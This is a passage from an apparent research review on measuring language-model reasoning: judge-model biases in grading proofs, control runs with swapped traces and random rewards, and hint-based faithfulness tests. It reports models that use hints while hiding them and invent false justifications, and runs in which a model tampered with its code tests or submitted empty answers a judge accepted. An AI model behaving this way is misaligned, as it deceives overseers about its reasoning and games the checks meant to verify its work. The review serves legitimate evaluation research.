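Cai and colleagues also tested arguments built with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, and these had no more effect on average than a plain justification. To persuade the judges, the text had to support the particular answer. Generic filler written like an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning copied from a different question made them much stricter.

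Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. On easy questions that they answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly, the judges rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that had no explanation and 77% of those that had a persuasive one. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted persuasion well on the main set of questions, while the openly available models did worst. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question first, helped on average but not for every judge.

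This experiment compared answers with and without explanations, not traces from before and after training, and its questions depended on images. It showed that plausible text alone can shift a judge's criterion. Researchers would need to test each training method to learn whether it makes traces more plausible in this way.

### How well judges grade proofs

A judge model is usually an ordinary language model with a set of instructions. In a typical example from *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), the prompt describes the model as an expert evaluator, supplies a question and two responses, and calls for the number of the better response with a brief reason. To grade a single trace, researchers give the model the problem, the trace and a rubric, and ask for a score. They may add a reference solution or a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points.

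Judge models grade proofs much more accurately when they have a reference solution and a marking scheme. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 competition proofs, written by three models, on a scale from 0 to 7, then tested judge models on the same proofs. A judge using OpenAI's o3 came within one point of the experts on 49.5% of the proofs when it had only the problem and general instructions, and on 76.5% when it also had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these additions, it overscored the worst proofs, which experts had scored from 0 to 2, by an average of 1.7 points. Overscoring weak proofs matters for claims about training because it hides the difference between a bad argument and a mediocre one.

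University mathematics is harder to grade. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts and seven judge models graded more than 1,300 proofs by five models. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, the highest rate of any judge model.

Gonzalez and colleagues report how many proofs each judge passed that experts had failed. One can calculate d′ and c from these figures and the overall pass rates, treating the experts' verdicts as correct.

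| Judge | Passes sound proofs | Passes flawed proofs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91% | 38.0% | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 39.6% | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 74.8% | 1.3 | −1.3 |

Llama distinguished sound proofs from flawed ones almost as well as DeepSeek-V3 did, even though it passed three-quarters of the flawed ones. Its main fault was leniency, which a higher passing score might partly correct. All three judges did better at this than the judge used for CoT-Pass@K, which approved altered and original solutions at about the same rate and so had a d′ of roughly zero.

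A stricter, more detailed rubric written for the particular course made little difference to the best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro. Its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the experts' under that rubric and 0.69 under the other one. The judges' leniency also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama's average score was 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, some judges were harsher than the experts, apparently because they penalized answers for omitting routine steps that a specialist would also leave out.

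Part of the error came from style. Gonzalez and colleagues found that the error of Llama and Qwen 2.5 Max had a weak positive correlation (about 0.16) with the density of mathematical typesetting in a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such pattern. Ma and colleagues read the mistakes of their best grader, ProofGrader, and found that it gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated techniques, even when their central claims were false.

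### Whose proofs a judge favors

A judge may also treat different models' writing differently. Ma and colleagues tested three judges on proofs by the same three models, giving every judge the reference solutions and marking schemes. The table shows the average difference between the judges' scores and the experts', with the typical size of the error in parentheses.

| Judge | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
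|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 (1.12) | +0.31 (0.78) | −0.07 (0.99) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 (1.23) | +1.42 (1.62) | +0.45 (1.18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 (1.18) | +0.96 (1.43) | +0.99 (1.50) |

Each judge made its largest errors on its own proofs, but this wasn't always favoritism, because o3 graded itself too harshly. DeepSeek-R1 overrated Gemini's proofs almost as much as its own, and all three judges scored Gemini's proofs higher than the experts did. Language models may have found those proofs persuasive. In the university proofs, Gonzalez and colleagues found that a judge's preference for its own model family was negligible once they accounted for proof quality. Keeping a model from grading its own traces is a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't have stopped the other two judges from overrating Gemini's proofs.

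### Reasons that don't explain the verdict

Researchers often ask a judge to explain its verdict, partly to check whether it graded for the right reasons, but the explanation can leave out what influenced the verdict.

*The Silent Judge* tested GPT-4o on pairs of answers to factual questions, adding a sentence to each answer that stated when it was written. When the first answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. When the dates were swapped on the same answers, it chose the first 42% of the time. Crediting an answer to a human or an expert also made it more likely to be chosen. Neither GPT-4o nor a second judge ever mentioned the labels when justifying its choices. Both cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

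*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with six judges, found exceptions. On factual questions, 46% of Gemma 3's justifications and 57% of Qwen3's mentioned the dates, but the dates still swayed both models, with shifts of 37 and 32 points respectively. On creative writing, almost no justifications mentioned the dates, but shifts of about 30 points remained.

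A date is arguably relevant to a factual question, these judges are old by current standards, and a label differs from a writing style. But a trained model's habits, such as frequent self-correction, could act as a similar cue, and a researcher might not detect that influence by reading the judge's explanations.

Detailed scoring schemes can also mislead readers about what a judge measured. Pathak and colleagues, whose ratings differed between two equally accurate models, had GPT-4o-mini score each trace from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The first three scores had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with each other. These qualities may go together in real traces, or the three scores may all reflect one overall judgment. That judgment could partly depend on whether the trace reached the correct answer, which the judge was given.

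In either case, a rise in all three scores after training would count as one piece of evidence rather than three. Factuality correlated less strongly with the others (0.35 to 0.61).

Human annotators came within one point of this judge's scores 78% of the time, but two people choosing scores from 1 to 5 at random would come within one point of each other 52% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 between the judge's scores and the annotators' is better evidence that the judge measured something real.

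### Good averages and bad verdicts

Good judge models can rank models much as experts do. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic grader for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. Across 14 models, its average scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

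Judges can also help choose among proofs. When Ma and colleagues had ProofGrader pick the best of 16 attempts at each problem, the chosen proofs scored an average of 4.14 out of 7, close to the 4.62 possible with perfect choices.

The results are much weaker on individual proofs. Luong and colleagues also asked several models to sort 1,000 proofs into four grades, from correct to incorrect. The best model, o3, matched the experts' grades on 54.0%, where guessing would give about 25%. These models had no reference solutions or guidelines, which explains some of the drop. The rest arises because averaging over many proofs reduces error, and grades on individual proofs lack that benefit. If a judge's typical error on one proof is 2 points out of 7, and the errors are independent, the error in its average over 30 proofs is 2/√30, or about 0.4 points.

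That does not help with a claim about a single trace. Suppose that 40% of a model's traces are valid and that a judge performs as GPT-5.2 Pro did on university proofs, approving 91% of valid traces and 38% of flawed ones. It will approve about 59% of all the traces, and nearly four in ten of those will be flawed. These mistakes affect any method that relies on the verdict for each trace, such as reading only the approved traces or training on them.

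Averaging doesn't remove every error from a comparison before and after training either. A judge's average score for a model consists of

the experts' average + the judge's bias toward that model + noise

Grading more traces reduces the noise but not the judge's bias. If the bias is the same for both versions of the model, subtracting one average from the other cancels it. If training changed the model's style in a way that the judge likes, the bias doesn't cancel and looks like an improvement.

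A correlation of 0.96 with experts' scores across 14 models is weak evidence that a judge can fairly compare two versions of one model. Experts' scores for the 14 models on the basic problems ranged from 11.9% to 89.0%, so a bias of several points would hardly change the ranking. Two versions of one model are likely to score much closer together. The o3 judge in the earlier table had almost no bias overall, but it underrated its own proofs by 0.37 points out of 7 and overrated Gemini's by 0.31. This would have shifted a comparison of the two by 0.68 points in Gemini's favor, however many proofs the judge graded.

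Researchers can estimate this kind of bias by having experts grade a sample of traces from each version and calculating the judge's average error on each. The o3 judge's typical error is about 1.3 points, so researchers could estimate the difference in bias to within about 0.4 points with 100 traces per version, or about 0.7 points with 30.

Most validation of judge models is not designed to detect whether they favor the way a particular model writes. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took more care than most when they scored how ten models planned chemistry experiments. They used two judges, never counted a judge's scores for its own traces, and had two researchers with chemistry expertise grade 60 traces without seeing the judges' scores or the models' names. The experts' grades supported the judges' scores for predicting experimental results, but supported the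 scores for designing experiments less consistently. However, 60 traces is only six per model, which is too few to reveal whether the judges had such a preference.

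## Comparison training runs that isolate style

Neither human graders nor judge models can reliably ignore style, so a control run changes the training instead of the grading. Researchers train two copies of the same model, one on the real material and one on material that looks the same but lacks the element they think caused the gain. If accuracy rises just as much without that element, the gain didn't depend on it.

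### What a control run can rule out

Four kinds of control are useful for claims about reasoning.

| Control run | What researchers change | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted traces | The steps no longer fit the problem | Problems, answers and format |
| Style-matched traces | Someone corrects the errors | The student model's wording and layout |
| Random or wrong rewards | The reward no longer depends on a right answer | Problems, algorithm and amount of training |
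| Repeated seeds | Only the random numbers used in training | Everything else |

If training on scrambled traces raises accuracy as much as training on real ones, valid steps were not necessary for the gain, but the model trained on real traces may still be using its steps. For example, real traces might add 20 points because the model learns to follow their steps, while scrambled traces add 20 points because any long text gives the model more computation before it answers.

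### Traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiment with corrupted traces. The researchers trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid so that a program could check the traces completely.

The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells to explore and a closed list of cells it has finished. At each step it takes the open cell with the lowest sum of distance traveled and estimated distance remaining, closes it, and adds its neighbors to the open list. The researchers recorded each operation as a short line of text. Their checker replays a model's trace and rejects it if, for example, the trace enters a wall, closes a cell that was never open, or leads to a path other than the model's answer.

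Each model had about 380 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a trace and a correct path. Some models trained on mazes without loops, others on grids with randomly scattered walls. For the control, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze had a different maze's trace but kept its own correct path.

This table shows how often the models found a legal path on four of the five types of test maze.

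| Training mazes | Traces | Loop-free | Long corridors | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Real | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Scattered walls | Real | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Scattered walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The swapped traces worked about as well as the real ones for the loop-free models and much better for some of the others, although models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. When the researchers mixed real and swapped traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They suggest that consistency in the training traces matters more than correctness.

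The models trained on swapped traces may also have done better simply because they wrote fewer malformed traces. About a third of the traces from the models trained on real ones were malformed, compared with 10% or less for the models trained on swapped ones. Writing a real A* trace requires keeping track of a particular maze over thousands of tokens, and a model that loses track may never reach an answer.

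### Validity under reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes, and accuracy rose for every model. The model trained on loop-free mazes with swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5% on loop-free mazes but still produced no valid traces. The model trained on scattered-wall mazes with real traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on scattered-wall mazes, while the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

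That last share covers only correct answers. The paper's appendix counts valid traces among all responses, which allows a fairer comparison. The table below lists those counts and the average accuracy on all five types of maze.

| Model trained on real traces | | Before | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Accuracy | 43.4% | 48.1% | 48.7% |
| | Valid traces | 42.6% | 47.1% | 47.8% |
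| Scattered walls | Accuracy | 44.7% | 60.8% | 68.1% |
| | Valid traces | 39.7% | 41.8% | 32.8% |

The abstract's claim that accuracy rose without "any improvements in trace validity" is too strong for the loop-free model. Its valid traces became more common at the same pace as its right answers, as Wen and colleagues' theory would predict. The scattered-wall model's accuracy rose 23 points, but it produced fewer valid traces after training than before. Rewarding right answers had made invalid traces with right answers more common, which the theory doesn't rule out.

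### From mazes to language models

Kambhampati and colleagues, whose group also ran the maze experiments, conclude that nobody should read traces as thought. They ask whether a trace leads to its answer by logic a reader can follow, not whether models reason as people do.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that because outcome rewards don't depend on the content of the trace, there is little reason to expect training to make that content valid. Models also do well after training on traces with the wrong content. Phrases like "aha" may therefore be only imitations of human text in the training data, and a trace may make sense to a reader only by accident. The researchers accept that traces help the model, but compare them to extra text in the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a person. They think users should check the answer and not treat the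 trace as a reason to trust it.

They also cite evidence from pretrained models. Their group fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on questions with correct answers but incorrect intermediate steps, and these models did better than ones fine-tuned on correct steps. Another group distilled mathematics solutions full of wrong calculations into a smaller model, which still performed much better than it had before. DeepSeek-R1's long traces produced the most accurate student models, but people in user studies rated the traces the hardest to interpret.

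The maze experiment itself generalizes less well. In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues repeated it with the pretrained model Qwen3-8B, using 50,000 loop-free mazes and A* traces written in English.

| Fine-tuned on | Loop-free | Long corridors | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Real traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

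Here, the model trained on real traces beat the model trained on swapped traces on every type of maze. The gap was 23 points on mazes with long corridors, where every right answer from the real-trace model had a valid trace. This important comparison came out the other way in the earlier results, though the paper calls the two sets of results "largely consistent". On four of the five maze types, the swapped-trace model did no better than a model trained on answers alone. Its scores are impressive only compared with those of the model before fine-tuning, which scored about 1% on loop-free mazes and may not have known the answer format.

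Each condition was run only once, and Qwen3-8B's earlier training may have included maze problems. Still, a model trained from scratch on mazes starts with no learned meanings for the words in a trace, while a pretrained model has already learned them, so content plausibly matters more for the pretrained one. The small models show that large gains are possible without valid traces, but not that content is irrelevant in large models. Kambhampati and colleagues' advice not to trust an answer just because its trace reads well applies whether or not content matters in large models.

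### Rewards with no information in them

Researchers can also corrupt the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems under several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A right answer | +29.1 points |
| The answer the starting model gave most often | +27.1 |
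| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Chance (half of all responses) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that real rewards did. A 20-point improvement on this model from some new reward therefore does not show that the reward taught the model anything.

The effect depended on the model family and the benchmark. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, though random rewards helped them less. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random and wrong rewards, and the OLMo models gained substantially only from real rewards. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than the models, the substitute rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and real rewards clearly helped more.

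Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to something the model already did. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers were right 61% of the time with code and at most 35% of the time without. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses containing code to about 95%. Simply making the model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

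Some of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Shao and colleagues found that even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could raise that score. Kou and colleagues measured 16.9% for the same starting model on the same benchmark, about a third of the figure here.

The 7.7-point difference between 29.1 and 21.4 may understate how much mathematics the model learned from real rewards, because the two runs changed the model differently. With real rewards, the use of code rose and then fell again as the model got better at solving problems in plain language.

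### Why would random rewards help?

In theory they shouldn't. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in reward programs, give a simple measure of how much a noisy reward can teach:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Here ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that get a reward and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that don't. The speed of learning should be proportional to J, so learning should stop when J is zero. Rewarding answers by coin flip gives J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A model can still learn a lot from a reward that is only partly random. In one cited study, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

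In a revised abstract from 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a detail of GRPO. The algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, typically 20%. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60%, but one at 1% only to 1.2%. Random rewards would then favor whatever the model already tended to write, such as Python.

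Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and accuracy often rose when they turned it off. They also got gains from random rewards with two other strong models, a distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, and argue that stronger models benefit because random rewards misdirect less of their training.

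Chen and colleagues' mathematics doesn't fully support that. In a group of 16 attempts of which 12 are right, real rewards would give the right attempts a total advantage of 3 (before scaling). By their formula, random rewards reduce that total by 3 on average, to zero. The formula also shows that the losses vary less when most attempts are right, so it can explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

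A third explanation is that random rewards help the model recall leaked test answers, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for Qwen on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of such recall in two Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. Chen and colleagues' distilled Llama doesn't settle whether this explanation is right, because they report signs that both its base model and its teacher had seen MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi treat the question as open.

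None of these explanations involves the model learning new mathematics from the reward. So whichever is right, a training method needs a random-reward control on the same model and a test on at least one other model family.

### Correcting the logic and keeping the style

Corrupted traces remove valid content and keep the style. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead improved the content of training solutions, with and without changing the style.

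The researchers began with a small student model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and collected one solution with a right answer for each of about 34,000 problems. Some of these solutions contained bad reasoning. In a puzzle about the ages of Anna and Kati, the student wrote the wrong equation and concluded that Kati was 16 instead of 15, but the two errors canceled and it got Anna's age right.

GPT-5.2 then revised the solutions under two different instructions. The first was to repair the logic and flow with as few changes as possible, and the second was to fix errors while imitating the student's style. A larger Qwen model also made a style-preserving version. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the student on each set of solutions and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

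| Training solutions | Logic | Style | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | Uncorrected | Student's | 37.06% |
| Revised by GPT-5.2 | Corrected | GPT-5.2's | 34.06% |
| Revised by GPT-5.2, imitating the student | Corrected | Closer to the student's | 38.21% |
| Revised by the larger Qwen, imitating the student | Corrected | Very close to the student's | 39.12% |

Ordinary revision made the training data worse for this student, even though a reward model scored the revised solutions higher. Between the two GPT-5.2 versions, the instruction to imitate the student's style added about 4 points. The 39.12% result is a less useful comparison because the reviser differs as well as the style. With the style roughly preserved, GPT-5.2's corrections added only about 1 point. Qian and colleagues conclude that corrections help a small model if they are written in a form the model can easily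 predict.

The runs only partly separate style from content. When GPT-5.2 imitated the student, it apparently also added passages such as "Key elements" and "Self-check". A judge model told to ignore formatting rated these solutions as further from the originals in content than the ordinary revisions were. The design also has no run on uncorrected solutions rewritten in GPT-5.2's style, so we can't tell whether that style does harm by itself or only in combination with the corrections.

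The study measured accuracy but not whether the student's own traces became more valid. Still, it shows how a change in style alone could be mistaken for a change in reasoning. If a new dataset raises a student's accuracy by 4 points, the dataset's solutions may be better argued, or they may just be written in a style closer to the student's own.

### One run per condition is not enough

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, the attempts that the model samples and, for a model trained from scratch, its initial weights. A number called the seed determines these choices. Two runs that differ only in their seeds usually end with different accuracies, and the spread in accuracy across such runs is called seed variation.

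If s is the standard deviation between seeds and researchers train n runs in each of two conditions, the typical chance difference between the two averages is

s × √(2/n)

Suppose s is 3 points. With one run per condition, chance typically produces a difference of 4.2 points, so a 4-point gain means very little. With five runs per condition, the typical chance difference falls to 1.9 points, and a 4-point gain becomes reasonably good evidence. Sampling 16 answers per question, as Qian and colleagues did, measures one trained model more precisely but doesn't show how much another run would differ.

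Valmeekam and colleagues retrained some of their maze models with a second seed. The scattered-wall model with real traces scored 64.9% on scattered-wall mazes, compared with 56.2% with the first seed. The swapped-trace model still beat it by 22 points, so that result looks reliable. In the loop-free models, swapped traces had only a 3-point advantage, which could be due to the choice of seed because each model was trained once.

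Trace validity also varied between the two runs. The appendix lists validity among right answers as 81.1% for the first run and 58.9% for the second. The column may be mislabeled, because the second run's figure is just below its accuracy in every row, as it would be if it were a percentage of all mazes. In that case, the second run's validity among right answers was about 91%. Either way, changing the seed moved validity by 10 points or more, which makes a single before-and-after comparison hard to trust.

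Qian and colleagues don't report repeating runs with different random seeds, but they did vary the learning rate and batch size. Depending on these settings, the model trained on its own solutions scored between 35.4% and 39.4%, and its lead over the model trained on GPT-5.2's ordinary revisions ranged from 0.2 to 5.4 points. The 4-point effect of style is no larger than that variation, so the experiment needs repeating.

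Seed variation also contributes to the dispute over clipping. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the runs in their main comparison did not improve, which seemed to confirm their explanation. They note in their appendix that runs without clipping can improve or get worse by chance, depending on the seed. Chen and colleagues did several runs without clipping and often saw gains.

Whether a run succeeds can depend on its random seed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge model supplied the reward and 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. In another experiment, the model learned to cheat in 2 of 8 runs by tampering with the program that tested its code. If a quarter of runs cheat, a researcher who trains three copies has a 42% chance of seeing no cheating.

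## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Control runs don't show whether the trained model's own traces are faithful, meaning that they describe what led the model to its answers. Researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, so they influence an answer in a way they control and check whether that influence appears in the trace.

### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues to prompts to push models toward particular answers, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The answers followed these cues, but the traces rarely mentioned them.

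The usual version now works with multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model's answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the second trace acknowledges the hint.

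The result is an admission rate:

admission rate = moves to the hinted option that the trace acknowledges / all moves to the hinted option

Some answers would have moved anyway, because a model often answers the same question differently on a second attempt. In those cases the model has nothing to admit. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, describe the standard correction, which divides the rate by a factor α between 0 and 1 and caps the result at 1. One can think of α as the share of moves that the hint really caused. With four options, a simple estimate comes from how often the model moves to the two options that were neither its first answer nor the hint:

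α = 1 − (moves to the other two options ÷ 2) / moves to the hinted option

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that always suggests an option the model didn't choose. With the hint, 200 answers change to the suggested option and 60 change to one of the other two options. If chance changes are spread evenly across the three options, about 30 of the 200 were due to chance, so α, the share due to the hint, is 170/200, or 0.85. If 51 of the 200 traces acknowledge the hint, the raw rate is 25.5% and the corrected rate is 51/170, or 30%.

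This correction fails when hints point to the right answer. Such a hint can only change a model's answer if the model got the question wrong the first time, and the model may simply solve the problem on its second attempt. Answers that change by chance therefore land on the hinted option more often than on the others, so the correction misses many of them and the model looks less faithful than it is. Researchers can avoid this by using only wrong hints, as Young did, or by dropping questions that the model sometimes gets right without a hint.

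### How often models acknowledge hints

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known hint test, on the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or fake metadata that contained an answer. Others were more troubling, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer. Some hints gave the right answer and others gave a wrong one.

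Across all types of hint, Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1 39%. For the group that included the unauthorized-access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

Young gave 12 open models wrong hints and found much higher rates of acknowledgment, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used hardly predicted its rate, but the type of hint strongly affected it. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor, and only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

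R1's admission rate was 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies graded traces differently. Anthropic's set also included hints that pointed to the right answer, which may have lowered its figure. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The admission rate therefore depends on the hints as well as the model, so a comparison before and after training has to use the same hints.

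A model may follow a different number of hints after training than before. Different models also vary in this respect. In Young's study, MiniMax-M2.5 followed 20.2% of hints and Qwen3.5-27B followed 44.6%. Suppose a model follows 40 of 100 hints before training and acknowledges 20 of them, then follows 10 after training and acknowledges 2. Its acknowledgment rate has fallen from 50% to 20%, but the number of answers that follow a hint without acknowledging it has also fallen, from 20 to 8. Researchers should report both the rate and the number of unacknowledged hints.

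Someone who reads only a model's final answers, and not its reasoning traces, may not learn that it used a hint. In Young's study, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

There are usually too many traces for people to read and judge whether each one acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from the 12 models. The table shows the percentage of traces each classifier counted as acknowledging the hint.

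| Classifier | All traces | Professor hints | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% | 96.8% | 97.5% | 66.5% |
| Keyword search, then three judge models for the rest | 82.6% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 69.7% | 53.9% | 68.3% | 81.0% |

Changing the classifier can reverse the ranking of two models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the second method and seventh under the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

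The classifiers disagreed most about professor hints. In 883 cases, the second method counted the hint as acknowledged and Sonnet did not, while the opposite happened only twice. In a typical case, a model writes that the professor suggested B, then adds that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. A keyword search counts the mention of the professor as an acknowledgment. Sonnet's instructions required the answer to depend on the hint, so it treated the mention as a passing remark.

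Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems closer to faithfulness, because every trace in the set comes from a case where the model chose a different option without the hint. If a trace mentions the professor but attributes the answer to the model's own analysis, it probably misreports why the answer changed. Sonnet may still have applied the standard incorrectly, and the study had no human labels to check it against.

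Such a disagreement could easily produce a false claim about training. If a model learned to mention the professor and then claim it had worked out the answer independently, its score would rise sharply under a keyword search but might not change under the stricter standard. Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range. A claim that training helped should be based on a gain that appears under both.

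### Reversed questions

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint tests plant one known cue and measure one behavior chosen in advance, which makes them artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) devised a test that needs no hint. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". The correct answer is yes to one and no to the other, so a model that regularly gives the same answer to both can't be applying a single rule.

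In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one attempt, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it was, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Each trace looks reasonable alone, but the model doesn't mention in either one that the order of the names made a difference.

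Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. To separate a hidden bias from ordinary mistakes, they counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Across all questions of the same kind, its answers had to lean toward yes or no by at least 5 points. And that lean had to favor the wrong answer on the question the model got wrong more often.

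By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful on 1.84% in its ordinary mode and on 0.04%, or two pairs, when it wrote a long trace first. These low rates are consistent with the hint tests because they are percentages of all pairs, including the many on which the model had no bias, while an admission rate covers only answers that a hint had changed.

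The test doesn't prove that the models chose an answer first and justified it afterward. The order of the names may instead affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then lead to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the models' internal states partly revealed the bias before the reasoning began, which favors the explanation that the answer came first.

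A model that answers both questions in a pair correctly can't fail the test, so training that taught it more facts could lower its failure rate without making it more open about its reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.84% and an earlier Claude model had a rate of 0.45%, though they were about equally accurate, so accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences. A study of training should still compare the model's two versions, before and after training, using question pairs on which they are similarly accurate.

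### Does training make traces more faithful?

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models describe the influence of hints more reliably than other models do. Like most of these results, this finding comes from comparing finished models, which can't isolate the effect of training. The few studies that follow one model through its training seem to conflict.

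Anthropic's researchers expected outcome-reward training on hard problems to make a model more faithful, because a model that relies more on its trace should be more likely to mention a hint there. They trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics and programming. The rate at which it mentioned hints it had used rose at first, by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, then leveled off at 28% on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the two gains are listed in the same order as the tests, the rates started at about 17% and 14%, and training added about 11 and 6 percentage points.

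Another experiment rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they acknowledged using the hints less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer. The reward didn't depend on mentioning the hints, so the models learned to use them without disclosing it.

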